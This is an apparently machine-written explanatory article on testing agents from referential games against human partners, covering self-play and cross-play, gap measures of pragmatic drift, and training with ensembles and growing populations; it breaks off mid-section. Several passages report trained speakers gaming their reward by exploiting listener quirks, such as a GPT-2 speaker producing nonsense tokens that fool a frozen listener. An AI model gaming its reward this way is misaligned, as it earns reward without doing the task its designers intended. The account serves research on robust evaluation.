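# Testing agents from referential games with unfamiliar human partners, against human-human accuracy

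## Referential games and the four ways to pair people and agents

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players. The speaker knows which of several objects is the target and sends a message about it. The listener reads the message and tries to pick the target. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the game to study how agents (here, neural networks that act and learn from the results) come to communicate. Two agents that play together for long enough usually get very good at the game, but often by using signals that nobody else understands. A high score between training partners is therefore poor evidence that an agent can talk to people. The direct test is to pair the agent with a person it has never met and compare their accuracy with that of two people playing the same game.

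*Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021), by Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou, uses a photograph game. In one example, the target is a photo of roller-skaters on a road with a white car behind them. The speaker sees only that photo and writes a caption of at most fifteen words. The paper's own agent wrote "A group of people with roller-skates on the road and a white car". The listener gets the caption and ten photos, the target plus nine distractors (candidates that are not the target), and chooses one. Both players receive a reward of 1 if the listener chooses the target and −0.1 otherwise. An older training method produced a caption for the same photo about people walking on the road. That caption would be good enough if the distractors were nine pictures of food, but it could easily lose the round if one of them showed pedestrians.

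With ten candidates, a listener that ignores the caption and guesses is right one time in ten. This chance level is one divided by the number of candidates. An accuracy figure means little without it, because 68% is modest with two candidates but impressive with ten. Games also differ in whether the speaker sees the distractors. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a single distractor and let the speaker see it, so a good speaker can mention whatever distinguishes the target.

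### Where the game comes from, and how two networks learn it

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain how language can rest on convention when nobody ever met to agree on one. He began with what he called coordination problems. If a phone call drops and both people want it back, one must redial while the other waits, but it hardly matters who does which. Another of his examples is choosing a language, where the important thing is to choose the one the neighbours use. Most theories of convention share the idea of equally good alternatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view.

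Lewis's signalling game turns the idea into a model of meaning. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and acts. Each state has one right act, which both players want. The signals start without meaning. They acquire it when the players settle on one of several possible signalling systems, a point that *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), a review, credits to Brian Skyrms.

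*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes how players can settle on a code in the smallest case, with two equally likely states, two messages and two acts. The sender has one urn per state, each holding one ball per message, and the receiver has one urn per message, each holding one ball per act. Each player draws at random from the relevant urn, so at first they succeed half the time. Suppose the state is 0, the sender draws message 0 and the receiver draws act 0. After this success, each player returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. When state 0 next comes up, the sender picks message 0 with probability 2/3, and the receiver answers that message correctly with probability 2/3. The chance of success in state 0 has risen from 1/2 to 11/18 (2/3 × 2/3, plus 1/3 × 1/2 for the other message). If the first success had involved message 1 instead, the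 added balls would have favoured the reverse code, which works equally well.

In 2016 and 2017, neural networks took over both roles in what *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) calls a modern version of Lewis's game. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) showed two networks a pair of photographs, told the sender which was the target, and let it send one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. They shuffled the photographs separately for each player, so symbols for "left" and "right" would not help. The sender's network gives each symbol a probability, and the program draws one using those probabilities. The receiver's choice of photograph is made the same way. The only feedback either network gets about the other is whether the round succeeded. After a success, a learning rule called REINFORCE adjusts the weights of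 both networks to make the choices they just made more likely. This works like the urns, except that each adjustment also changes what the networks do with similar pictures.

After 50,000 training games, the pairs were right in 99 to 100% of test rounds, though their codes had very little in common. With 100 symbols available, one sender design used 58 and another used 2, apparently to separate living from non-living things.

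### Why a stranger cannot read the code

The reward does not favour any code over its rearrangements. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) explain that if the sender permutes the bits in the channel and the receiver adapts to match, the pair earns the same reward as before. But a sender and receiver with different permutations fail when paired.

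Suppose there are n objects and a speaker sends a different signal, σ(t), for each target t. The listener inverts σ to recover t. Now let π be any permutation of the n signals. If a new speaker sends π(σ(t)), a new listener can undo π and then invert σ, which also recovers t every time. There are n! permutations of n signals, so there are n! codes with 100% accuracy.

The next case combines the speaker from one pair with the listener from another pair, which arrived independently at a code τ. This listener is right about t only when σ(t) = τ(t). If training is equally likely to end in any of the codes, that happens with probability 1/n for each object, so the two codes agree on n × 1/n = 1 object on average, and expected accuracy across pairs is 1/n, which is chance. With three objects, for example, one of the listener's six possible codes matches the speaker's on all three objects, three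 match on one object and two match on none, for an average of (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1 match. With ten objects, there are 3,628,800 possible codes and the expected accuracy is 10%.

Pairs vary widely around that average, so measuring it takes a good number of pairs. With ten objects, about 37% of the mismatched pairs don't agree on any object. With two objects, half the pairs understand each other perfectly and the other half get every round wrong.

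Accuracy also stays at chance if each round shows only k of the n objects. The listener decodes the signal as the target with probability 1/n, and as one of the visible distractors with probability (k − 1)/n, in which case it loses. Otherwise it decodes an object that isn't shown and has to guess among the k that are. Its expected accuracy is therefore 1/n + (n − k)/n × 1/k = 1/k.

Bullard and colleagues got this result in practice. With five equally likely targets and no penalty for sending any message, agents from separate training runs scored 0.20 together, even under a training method designed for unfamiliar partners. The score rose to 0.93 when messages carried different penalties and some targets came up more often than others, because each side could work out alone that the messages with the lowest penalties should go with the most common targets. In that same setting, agents given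 ordinary joint training scored 0.95 with their training partners but 0.24 with strangers. A listener that always guessed the most common target would have scored 0.44, so trusting the wrong code can be worse than ignoring the message. The chance level is one divided by the number of candidates only when all targets are equally likely.

This result may not fully carry over to people, because the derivation assumes that all codes are equally likely. That assumption fails when signals resemble something or already have a meaning. Kim's agents, for instance, draw sketches, which can look like their targets, and a person comes to the game already knowing a language such as English. But English is only one of the n! possible codes, and an agent that has learned from reward alone is no more likely to arrive at it than at any other.

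Human language data improves those odds, though the early results were modest. In a later experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues had their 2016 sender learn 100 object names alongside the game. They showed people one of the sender's words with two images and asked which image fitted better. Ten people judged each of 298 image pairs, all of which the sender's own partner had got right. People were right 68% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. In one case, the sender produced "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people chose the correct image.

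### Self-play, cross-play and two meanings of "zero-shot"

Self-play accuracy is the accuracy of a speaker and a listener that trained together, and cross-play accuracy is that of a pair that trained separately. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) arrange these scores in a square grid. They run the same training S times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and every later random choice), pair speaker i with listener j, and write the score in row i, column j. The mean of the S diagonal cells is the self-play score, and the mean of the other S(S − 1) cells is the cross-play score. Five runs give 5 self-play cells and 20 cross-play cells.

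Self-play and cross-play scores can be very far apart. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents trained with one standard method scored 23.97 out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

Zero-shot coordination means succeeding with a new partner without practising together. In the strict sense, which comes from Hu and colleagues, several designers build agents independently and can agree beforehand only on a learning method. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical, the expected reward is 1/10. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, it becomes the best choice, because it is the only one that both strangers can single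 out. Agents trained in self-play would never settle on it, because each of the other nine is worth more. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, trains an agent with partners whose actions and observations are randomly relabelled in ways that leave the game unchanged, so arbitrary choices no longer improve its reward. In a referential game with free signals and equally likely targets, no signal stands out like the 0.9 lever, so the strict problem has no solution better than chance.

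Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a flaw in the strict definition. Other-play can have several best solutions that are incompatible with each other, so the designers also need a rule for breaking ties. With such a rule the method is provably optimal, but zero-shot coordination should not need an arbitrary tie-break. Treutlein and colleagues suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code.

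Few researchers have the resources to have independent teams build everything twice, so the usual evaluation, as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes it, pairs agents from independent training runs. Wolski and colleagues tested whether running one program with different seeds inflates the results. They compared 11 variants of an other-play program on the card game Yokai. The mean cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, which supports using different seeds of one program, at least for this game and method.

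The loose sense covers any first meeting, including one with a person. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* when they count humans among the unseen partners. Unlike a partner in the strict setting, a person has not run the designers' learning method and already has shared names for things. Chirra and colleagues also point out that people often agree on conventions before a game without ever training together, as Hanabi players do about hints. In a referential game, English serves as such a convention.

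An agent that plays well with copies trained from other seeds may still play poorly with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with two agents. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with copies from other seeds, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The other-play agent did better with people, at 15.75, but this is still far below the score of about 22 that such agents reach in cross-play. The participants were not expert players, so some of the drop may be due to skill rather than conventions. A score for two club members playing together would help to separate the two causes.

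Cross-play between agents has become much easier. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies as program code and refine them using only self-play. On the first layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, policies written by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 in self-play and 191 in cross-play, compared with 172 and 36 for conventional self-play training. Chirra and colleagues still call high cross-play between seeds necessary but not sufficient. Their human-like partners in Hanabi were bots, some trained on records of human games.

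### The four pairings

Write A(speaker, listener) for the accuracy of a pairing, with h for a human and a for an agent. The speaker always comes first.

| Pairing | Speaker | Listener | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(h,h) | person | person | how well people do with these images and these rules |
| A(a,h) | agent | person | whether people understand the agent's messages |
| A(h,a) | person | agent | whether the agent understands people's messages |
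| A(a,a) | agent | agent | whether two agents share a code, human or not |

The last row covers self-play, cross-play and a case in between. Where the difference matters, A(a,a′) can denote accuracy with a listener from another training run. The case in between is the fixed listener of Lazaridou and colleagues (2020), which is trained on human captions beforehand and then stays unchanged, whereas a joint listener trains together with the speaker. They expected a speaker trained with a fixed listener to do better with people, because that listener cannot adapt to a private code. The fixed listener is still a network, though, so a score with it is only a proxy for A(a,h).

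The two mixed pairings need separate measurements. Gupta and colleagues mention the possibility of an agent that consistently calls cats onions. Its training partner may understand it perfectly, so A(a,a) stays at 100%. A person who meets it for the first time will look for an onion, so every round with a cat lowers A(a,h). A(h,a) might not fall at all, because the listener is a separate network and may well have learned from human captions that "cat" means cat and from its partner that "onion" means cat. The reverse can also happen. A speaker that sticks to a few plain captions could do well with people while the agent's listener struggles with the ways people describe things.

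A(h,h) involves no agent, but it is needed to interpret A(a,h). If A(a,h) is 70%, the agent has a serious problem if two people reach 95% on the same rounds, but a better speaker could gain very little if they reach only 72% because the photographs are nearly identical. Gupta and colleagues therefore had pairs of people play the game too, and used the gap between an agent's accuracy and theirs as a measure of pragmatic drift, a growing difference between what an agent uses a message to convey and what a person takes it to mean.

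## Two ways to define the gap, and what each says about pragmatic drift

Gupta and colleagues took the idea of pragmatic drift from the 2020 paper by Lazaridou and colleagues, which measured it differently. The 2020 paper compares an agent's accuracy when playing with people to its accuracy with its own training partner, not to the accuracy of two people playing together. For one speaker in the 2020 experiment, the first comparison gives a gap of −1 percentage point and the second gives a gap of 19.

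### Three kinds of drift

Language drift occurs when an agent that starts with some human language loses it while training for reward. The reward depends only on whether the listener picks the target, so it doesn't keep the agent's English intact. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three forms of drift.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. One speaker described a scene with a tent as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Semantic drift is a loss of literal accuracy about the target. Another speaker produced "the tent is in the tree", which is good English, but this speaker used "tree" to mean the ground.

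Pragmatic drift, the growing difference between intended and understood meaning, can occur even when the message is fluent and true. In one test round the message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the speaker's training partner chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, perhaps that Mike's hat is yellow, or even that the target's pixels are darker.

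The names follow the distinction in linguistics between semantics, the literal meaning of an expression, and pragmatics, the part of its meaning that depends on context, as Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*. Their example is "it's nice out today", which can be an invitation, a comparison with yesterday's weather or a joke about the rain. Listeners can usually tell which is meant because they share the situation and much of the same background with the speaker. Two networks that have played thousands of rounds together also share a background, but a stranger does not have it.

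Anyone can spot structural and semantic drift by reading the messages next to the pictures. Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because the message may look fine. An evaluator would need to know what a person took the message to mean, so Lazaridou and colleagues use how often people pick the right picture as a proxy.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) uses "semantic drift" more broadly, for any divergence in meaning between jointly trained agents and the language they started from. That would include the "Mike has a hat" case, so a paper that reports only semantic drift may also be describing pragmatic drift.

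### The 2020 experiment

Lazaridou and colleagues used Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 artificial pictures in which two characters, Mike and Jenny, do things like sit by a fire or run into a bear. Each picture has about six human-written captions, which tend to describe different things, so a speaker has to choose what to mention.

Both players see the same two pictures, so chance accuracy is 50%. The researchers built an easy test set and a difficult one, each with 1,000 pairs, based on how similar the two pictures were. The figures below all come from the difficult set.

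The speakers differ in how they combine English with reward:

- The emergent-code speaker learns from reward alone. It has 100 symbols and no English data.
- The greedy captioner learns from human captions and never trains on the game. It describes the target without taking the distractor into account, choosing the most probable word at each step.
- Reward finetuning starts with a captioner and lets the game's reward change all its weights. A common safeguard is a KL term, a penalty that grows as the speaker's word probabilities move away from the captioner's. The version in the table below has no such term.
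- The two rerankers leave the captioner's weights alone. The captioner proposes 20 captions, and a separate component, trained on reward, picks one. The product-of-experts (PoE) reranker learns a score for how well each caption suits this particular pair of pictures. Its regularised version also takes account of how probable the captioner finds the caption, and the unregularised version ignores that.
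- The noisy-channel reranker learns to predict which picture a listener would choose after each caption, and combines this with the captioner's probabilities.

There is also a speaker that learns nothing. It picks one of the target's human-written captions at random.

The speakers played with their training partners (the joint listeners), a fixed listener, and people. The fixed listener had learned from human captions that shared few words with the distractor's captions. People gave 400 judgements per speaker, and the researchers mixed messages from several similar speakers in each session to keep people from getting used to one speaker's habits.

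Accuracy with the joint listener predicted people's accuracy poorly. The emergent-code speaker had the highest joint accuracy, at 98%, but people playing with it were at chance. Accuracy with the fixed listener was a much better predictor, and was within 8 points of people's accuracy for every speaker that generated its own English.

That holds only if the fixed listener is not used in training. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained some speakers using rewards from the fixed listener, one of them reached 80% with that listener but only 68% with people. The likely reason, according to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, is that a fixed listener prevents most drift, but a speaker can still learn to exploit its quirks.

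### The two gaps and the identity that links them

In the A(speaker, listener) notation, the measure of Lazaridou and colleagues is the self-play gap:

self-play gap = A(a,a) − A(a,h)

The measure of Gupta and colleagues is the ceiling gap:

ceiling gap = A(h,h) − A(a,h)

When the agent is the listener, the ceiling gap becomes A(h,h) − A(h,a). The corresponding self-play gap is A(a,a) − A(h,a).

Adding and subtracting A(h,h) in the first formula gives an identity:

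A(a,a) − A(a,h) = [A(a,a) − A(h,h)] + [A(h,h) − A(a,h)]

The self-play gap equals the ceiling gap plus the margin by which agent pairs are more accurate than human pairs. This margin is negative when agent pairs are less accurate. The two gaps are equal only when agent pairs and human pairs are equally accurate, and there is no general reason to expect that.

The next table applies both formulas to the 2020 results. The human-human ceiling of 97% comes from games in which the human speaker chose among the existing captions. The last three columns are in percentage points.

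| Speaker | Joint listener, A(a,a) | Human listener, A(a,h) | Self-play gap | A(a,a) − A(h,h) | Ceiling gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent code | 98% | 50% | 48 | +1 | 47 |
| Reward finetuning, no KL term | 82% | 62% | 20 | −15 | 35 |
| Greedy captioner | 77% | 78% | −1 | −20 | 19 |
| PoE reranker, unregularised | 92% | 81% | 11 | −5 | 16 |
| Random human caption | 74% | 81% | −7 | −23 | 16 |
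| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 86% | −3 | −14 | 11 |

The two gaps are almost the same for the emergent code, because its pair happens to match the human ceiling. They differ by 20 points for the captioner and by at least 5 points for everything else.

### Why a ceiling gap is not always drift

The captioner has a ceiling gap of 19 points even though it has no private code. Its joint listener learned from its captions, but the captioner never changed in response, so the two could not develop private meanings. The captioner does badly with people because it ignores the distractor, so it can't select the details that matter, and because it sometimes describes the picture incorrectly.

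The ceiling gap alone would not distinguish the random human caption from the unregularised PoE reranker, because people fall 16 points short of the ceiling with both. A person wrote every random caption, but people still fall short because the caption often describes something that both pictures have in common. The reranker's joint listener got 92% right, compared with 74% for the random captions, so it was probably picking up something that people were not.

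The ceiling gap also adds no information beyond a speaker's accuracy with people, because it is that accuracy subtracted from the same 97% for every speaker in the table. Gupta and colleagues concluded that their method suffered the least pragmatic drift of those they compared. They showed that people did best with it, which is a good result but isn't specifically about drift. Their speakers had a vocabulary of 100 words and learned from 5,000 captions, and an agent with those limits would probably fall short of a human speaker even if it used every word exactly as people do.

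### Why a self-play gap depends on the partner

The self-play gap avoids this problem for the captioner, because a speaker with no private code has a gap near zero. But the gap also depends on the training partner's skill, which has nothing to do with people.

People were right 69% of the time with each of two other speakers in the 2020 experiment, but the speakers' self-play gaps differed. One speaker came from reward finetuning with a KL term, and its joint listener scored 79%, a gap of 10 points. The other learned captioning and the game at the same time, and its joint listener scored 90%, a gap of 21 points. Someone choosing an agent to work with people has no reason to prefer either, although the second has probably developed more of a private code.

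The self-play gap can also miss a private code when the agent's partner is weak. Suppose a joint listener uses private meanings to win rounds that people lose, amounting to 10% of all rounds, but has such poor vision that it loses another 10% that people win. Its accuracy is the same as theirs, so the gap is zero. The noisy-channel reranker's gap of −3 therefore shows that people did about as well with its messages as its partner did, but not that the pair had no private conventions.

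The opposite error is to infer a private code when the agent is just a better listener. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people read a GPT model's descriptions of synthetic flags and tried to pick the right flag out of ten. They averaged 85% when the descriptions were in natural language and 43% in a condition meant to produce efficient messages. A GPT listener beat them in both. The paper suggests that GPT may be better at the task, or better at decoding messages from a similar model. Only the second would be a private code. A test with human-written descriptions would help separate the two explanations, because a listener that is only better at matching flags should beat people on those too, making A(h,h) − A(h,a) negative.

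"Drift" implies change over time, so a gap measured once, after training, can't show it. The captioner is a useful baseline because reward finetuning and the rerankers all build on a captioner of this kind. Relative to it, reward finetuning without a KL term raised accuracy with the joint listener from 77% to 82% and lowered accuracy with people from 78% to 62%. This is very clear evidence of harmful drift. However, the accuracies can't show which kind of drift was responsible, and a speaker that repeats "camping" has structural problems too.

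The unregularised PoE reranker's joint accuracy rose from 77% to 92%, and its self-play gap grew by 12 points. Its accuracy with people also rose, from 78% to 81%, although a difference of 3 points is roughly one standard error with 400 judgements per speaker. By the definition, the reranker has probably drifted, since its partner interprets its messages more accurately than people do. The self-play gap alone would be misleading, because it would make this look like a milder version of what happened to reward finetuning, even though accuracy with people did not visibly fall.

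### What studies from 2025 and 2026 report

Recent studies with human partners tend to report accuracies without using either gap to measure drift. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained speakers in simulated games and tested them with human listeners. They also collected 42 human-human games as a reference, but did not use the comparison to measure drift.

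Two studies from 2026 report enough pairings to calculate both gaps. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used ten tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. Two players took turns describing a figure for the other to find, and each figure came up once in each of five blocks. The AI player was GPT-5, and in the AI-AI games two copies of it played each other. The copies had not trained together for this game, but they are the nearest equivalent to a self-play pair. Because players swapped roles, the accuracy for mixed pairs combines A(a,h) and A(h,a).

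Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, kept the roles separate. One player described 12 baskets in order, and the other tried to find them among 16 while the two chatted freely. The AI player was GPT-5.2. The table gives first-round results for pairs in which the AI described and a person matched.

| Game | A(h,h) | Human and AI | A(a,a) | Self-play gap | Ceiling gap |
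|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, first block | 81% | 54% | 56% | 2 | 27 |
| Jones and colleagues, last block | 93% | about 70% | 99% | about 29 | about 23 |
| Zeng and colleagues, first round, AI describes | 80% | 85% | 90% | 5 | −5 |

In the first block of the tangram game, the self-play gap was only 2 points because GPT-5 did about as badly with AI partners as with people. The problem shows up in the ceiling gap, which was 27 points. By the last block, mixed pairs had improved by about 16 points, but the self-play gap had grown to about 29 because AI pairs had improved far more. An evaluator who tracked only the self-play gap would have wrongly concluded that communication with people was getting worse.

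In the basket game, the gaps have opposite signs. The self-play gap is positive, as it would be with a private code, but the ceiling gap is negative because people did slightly better when GPT-5.2 described the baskets than when another person did. The negative sign is tentative, since only 17 pairs had an AI describing to a person and 32 pairs were both human. When the roles were reversed, so that a person described and GPT-5.2 matched, first-round accuracy was the lowest of all four pairings. The ceiling gap is therefore positive when the model listens, which an average over both roles would have hidden.

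### Measures that use something other than accuracy

Neither gap measures how much work the listener has to do. A speaker could reach the ceiling by describing everything in the picture at length. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) combines accuracy and length in one distance. In its task, a speaker describes an object in a photograph and a listener clicks on it. People clicked on the right object 92.5% of the time with human-written descriptions, which averaged 3.4 words, and 75.2% of the time with descriptions from the untrained base model, which averaged 15.4 words.

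The distance expresses each shortfall as a fraction of the base model's shortfall:

d = √(x² + y²), where

x = (human accuracy − speaker accuracy) / (human accuracy − base accuracy)

y = (speaker length − human length) / (base length − human length)

A negative x or y counts as zero. Human descriptions therefore have a distance of 0, and the base model has a distance of √2, or 1.41. One trained speaker reached 80.0% with 9.5 words, so its x is 12.5/17.3 = 0.72, its y is 6.1/12.0 = 0.51, and its distance d is 0.88.

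The most accurate speaker reached 86.0%, which makes its ceiling gap 6.5 points instead of 12.5. But it used 18.1 words, and its distance is 1.29. Which of the two speakers ranks higher depends on whether length matters. It probably does to a person listening to the descriptions, since people took 8.8 seconds on average to find the object with the longer descriptions and 7.0 seconds with the shorter ones.

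Wright and Suhr also tested their speakers with a machine listener, which found the right object for 46% of the base model's descriptions, compared with 75% for people. But the machine had to draw a box that closely matched the target's, whereas people only had to click inside it, and a description counted as successful if two out of three people did so. Subtracting one figure from the other would therefore capture the difference in scoring rules as well as the difference between listeners.

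A more radical alternative replaces the human ceiling with a literal baseline. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) does this for Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. Each time someone plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In the paper's worked example, eight equally likely possibilities remain for a card and three are playable, so the failure probability is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. A positive gap means players fail less often than expected from the literal information alone.

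The gap was 26.2 points when two people played together and 16.4 points for people's plays with AI partners. It was −0.6 points between rule-based AI agents, though most of their plays had no chance of failing. People's actual failure rate varied widely with the AI partner, from 14.4% to 34.4% across three agents, even though the cards they played had similar literal failure probabilities (38% to 41%). People failed most often with the only agent that did not take intent into account when choosing its hints.

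Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what they have seen and heard, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. When the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap shows that the partner's choices conveyed something more. A gap of zero does not show that they conveyed nothing more, because an agent that plays only cards it is certain about has a gap of exactly zero whatever its partner does. A large gap does not mean skilful play either. In Fukushima and Puphal (2026), *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, the most advanced agents averaged 24.16 points per game and people averaged 18.52, but people had the larger convention gap.

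Fukushima and Puphal also point out that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed but not what it was. The same is true of a self-play gap. A literal baseline could help to find the convention in a referential game too. If a message is literally true of m candidates, a listener that relies only on literal meaning is right with probability 1/m. "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures, so the baseline is 50%. If a joint listener gets 90% of such rounds right and people get 50%, the messages in those rounds are the place to look for private meanings. To compute the baseline, someone has to check which candidates each message is true of. Human accuracy is needed as well, because people also read more into a message than its literal content, for example by asking why the speaker mentioned the hat.

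### Which gap to report

An evaluator should publish A(h,h), A(a,h), A(h,a) and A(a,a) separately, all measured on the same images with the same scoring rule. Readers can then calculate whichever gap they need. They can't recover the four accuracies if the paper reports only a gap.

The ceiling gap is the right measure of how far an agent falls short of a human partner, with separate figures for speaking and listening. It shouldn't be called "pragmatic drift" without further evidence, since even the random human captions have a ceiling gap of 16 points. Accuracy with people is enough for choosing between agents on the same game, ideally alongside message length.

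Evaluators can check whether joint training has produced a private code by measuring the self-play gap before and after training. They should report the change in A(a,h) alongside it, because a growing self-play gap means something different when people's accuracy has fallen, as with reward finetuning, than when it has held steady, as with the PoE reranker. If they can't run human games at every checkpoint, they can use a fixed listener between rounds of human games, provided the speaker has never trained with it.

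## Training agents for unfamiliar partners and testing them on each other first

Games with people are slow and expensive, so most of the work on an agent happens before it plays with people. The main decision is which partners to train it with. Every learned listener has quirks, and a speaker that gets its reward from a listener tends to exploit those quirks whether or not people share them. Training methods differ mainly in how hard they make it for the speaker to do this.

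### Training with one listener

The more parts of a speaker and its joint listener can change during training, the more room the two agents have to develop private meanings. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this with a speaker that could only send human-written captions of the target and learned from reward which one to pick. When reward trained only the component that picks the caption, people were right 92% of the time and the joint listener 88%. When reward also trained the speaker's image network, the figures were 90% and 92%. When it trained both agents' image networks, people's accuracy fell to 88% and the joint listener's rose to 96%. The self-play gap went from −4 to +8 points, even though every message was grammatical English. A designer who has to use a joint listener should therefore freeze every part that doesn't need to learn from reward.

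A fixed listener can't change, so it can't develop new conventions with a speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with rewards from the fixed listener. All figures are for the difficult test set.

| Speaker | People, after training with a joint listener | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward finetuning, with KL term | 69% | 75% | 81% |
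| Captioning and game learned together, low weight on captioning | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| PoE reranker, unregularised | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 87% | 88% |

People did better with three of the four speakers after the change, but the gains are modest. If each figure is based on about 400 judgements, the difference between two figures has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so even the gains of 5 and 6 points are not conclusive.

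A fixed listener that supplies the training rewards is also no longer a reliable proxy for people. When the PoE reranker had trained with a joint listener, the fixed listener and people both scored 81% with it. After retraining with the fixed listener, the fixed listener scored 93% and people scored 86%. An evaluator who trains with a fixed listener therefore needs a second one, trained on different captions, for testing.

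### Why an ensemble of listeners helps

A frozen listener misleads a speaker when it is confident about nonsensical messages. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, isolated this problem in a game with three pictures of coloured shapes, where chance accuracy is 33%. They trained speakers with a frozen listener and then tested them with an unfamiliar one.

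The result depended on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the speaker could use. With the 15 that occur in descriptions of these shapes, the speaker scored 90% with its training listener on new games and 80% with the new listener. With the 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2, it scored 94% with its training listener and 36% with the new one. Only 1% of the tokens it produced were related to the shapes. It had learned to produce strings of unrelated tokens that happened to make its training listener more likely to pick the right picture.

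The speaker's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, explains why it does this:

loss = −log L(t | u)

L(t | u) is the probability that the listener assigns to the target t after the message u. If this is 0.98 for an odd string and 0.95 for "blue circle", the losses are 0.02 and 0.05, so training favours the odd string. Networks often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data, whereas a sensible listener would spread its probability evenly over the three pictures when the message is nonsense.

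Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with an ensemble, whose probability for the target is the average over n listeners:

loss = −log [(L₁(t | u) + … + Lₙ(t | u)) / n]

Each listener learned from different data and started from a different seed. They were all at least 92% accurate on normal descriptions, but their predictions differed on nonsense. Suppose one of ten listeners gives the target a probability of 0.98 after the odd string and the other nine give it 1/3 on average. The ensemble's probability is then about 0.40 and the loss is 0.92. If all ten give the target a probability of 0.95 after "blue circle", the loss for that description is still 0.05, so the plain description now has a much lower loss than the odd string.

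With up to 30 listeners, the gap between training listeners and new listeners closed. Wang and colleagues also tried a substitute that takes less compute, running one listener many times with a random tenth of its units switched off (dropout). This did not work, as the variants still assigned high confidence to nonsense, probably because they all came from the same network and shared its mistakes.

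Even with 30 listeners, only 48% of the speaker's tokens were in the vocabulary of the shape descriptions. The new listeners could cope with the other 52%, but a person might not.

### From a static population to a growing one

The listeners in an ensemble are frozen, so they don't learn from the speaker. In a population, many speakers and listeners keep learning from each other, which should make quirks less useful because a quirk that suits one partner will confuse another. Gupta and colleagues argue that this benefit fades in a static population, where the same agents train together throughout. The agents differ at first because they start with different random weights, but with enough training they can all adapt to each other and settle on the same private conventions.

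L2C, an earlier method by Lowe and colleagues, tries to avoid this by training several populations separately, then training a meta-agent to adapt to all of them. But the populations differ only in their random seeds, which Gupta and colleagues consider too little variety for natural language.

Another option is to make the partners differ on purpose. For the referential game in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021) trained listeners on different datasets, so that each understood some languages better than others. The speaker learns to predict from earlier rounds how a particular listener will respond, and picks the description most likely to lead that listener to the target. This helps after a few rounds, but the speaker has no earlier rounds to learn from when it sends its first message to a stranger.

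Gupta and colleagues let the population grow during training:

1. **Supervised start.** A speaker and a listener learn from 5,000 images with human descriptions. The speaker learns to produce the description, and the listener learns to find the image it belongs to.
2. **Storing copies.** The program adds a copy of the current speaker to one buffer and a copy of the current listener to another.
3. **Training the meta-agents.** A meta-listener trains with all the speakers in the buffer, and a meta-speaker trains with all the listeners, for 60 updates.
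4. **Training new agents.** The latest speaker plays the game with the meta-listener, and the latest listener plays with the meta-speaker, for 80 updates.
5. **Renewed supervised training.** The two new agents get 25 updates on the 5,000 human descriptions. The program then returns to step 2 with these agents.

The loop ends when the meta-agents stop improving. They then train on the human descriptions once more before taking the final tests. Each buffer holds at most 200 agents. Once it is full, the program keeps a uniform random sample of all past agents, so recent agents don't automatically replace early ones.

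A meta-listener can't rely on one speaker's quirks because it has to understand every speaker in the buffer. Each new speaker then learns with a listener trained on all the earlier speakers, which is meant to produce new behaviour rather than repeat theirs. The agents' language could still drift away from English, and the supervised updates counteract that drift.

### The losses

The supervised losses are the ordinary ones for writing captions and for choosing among images:

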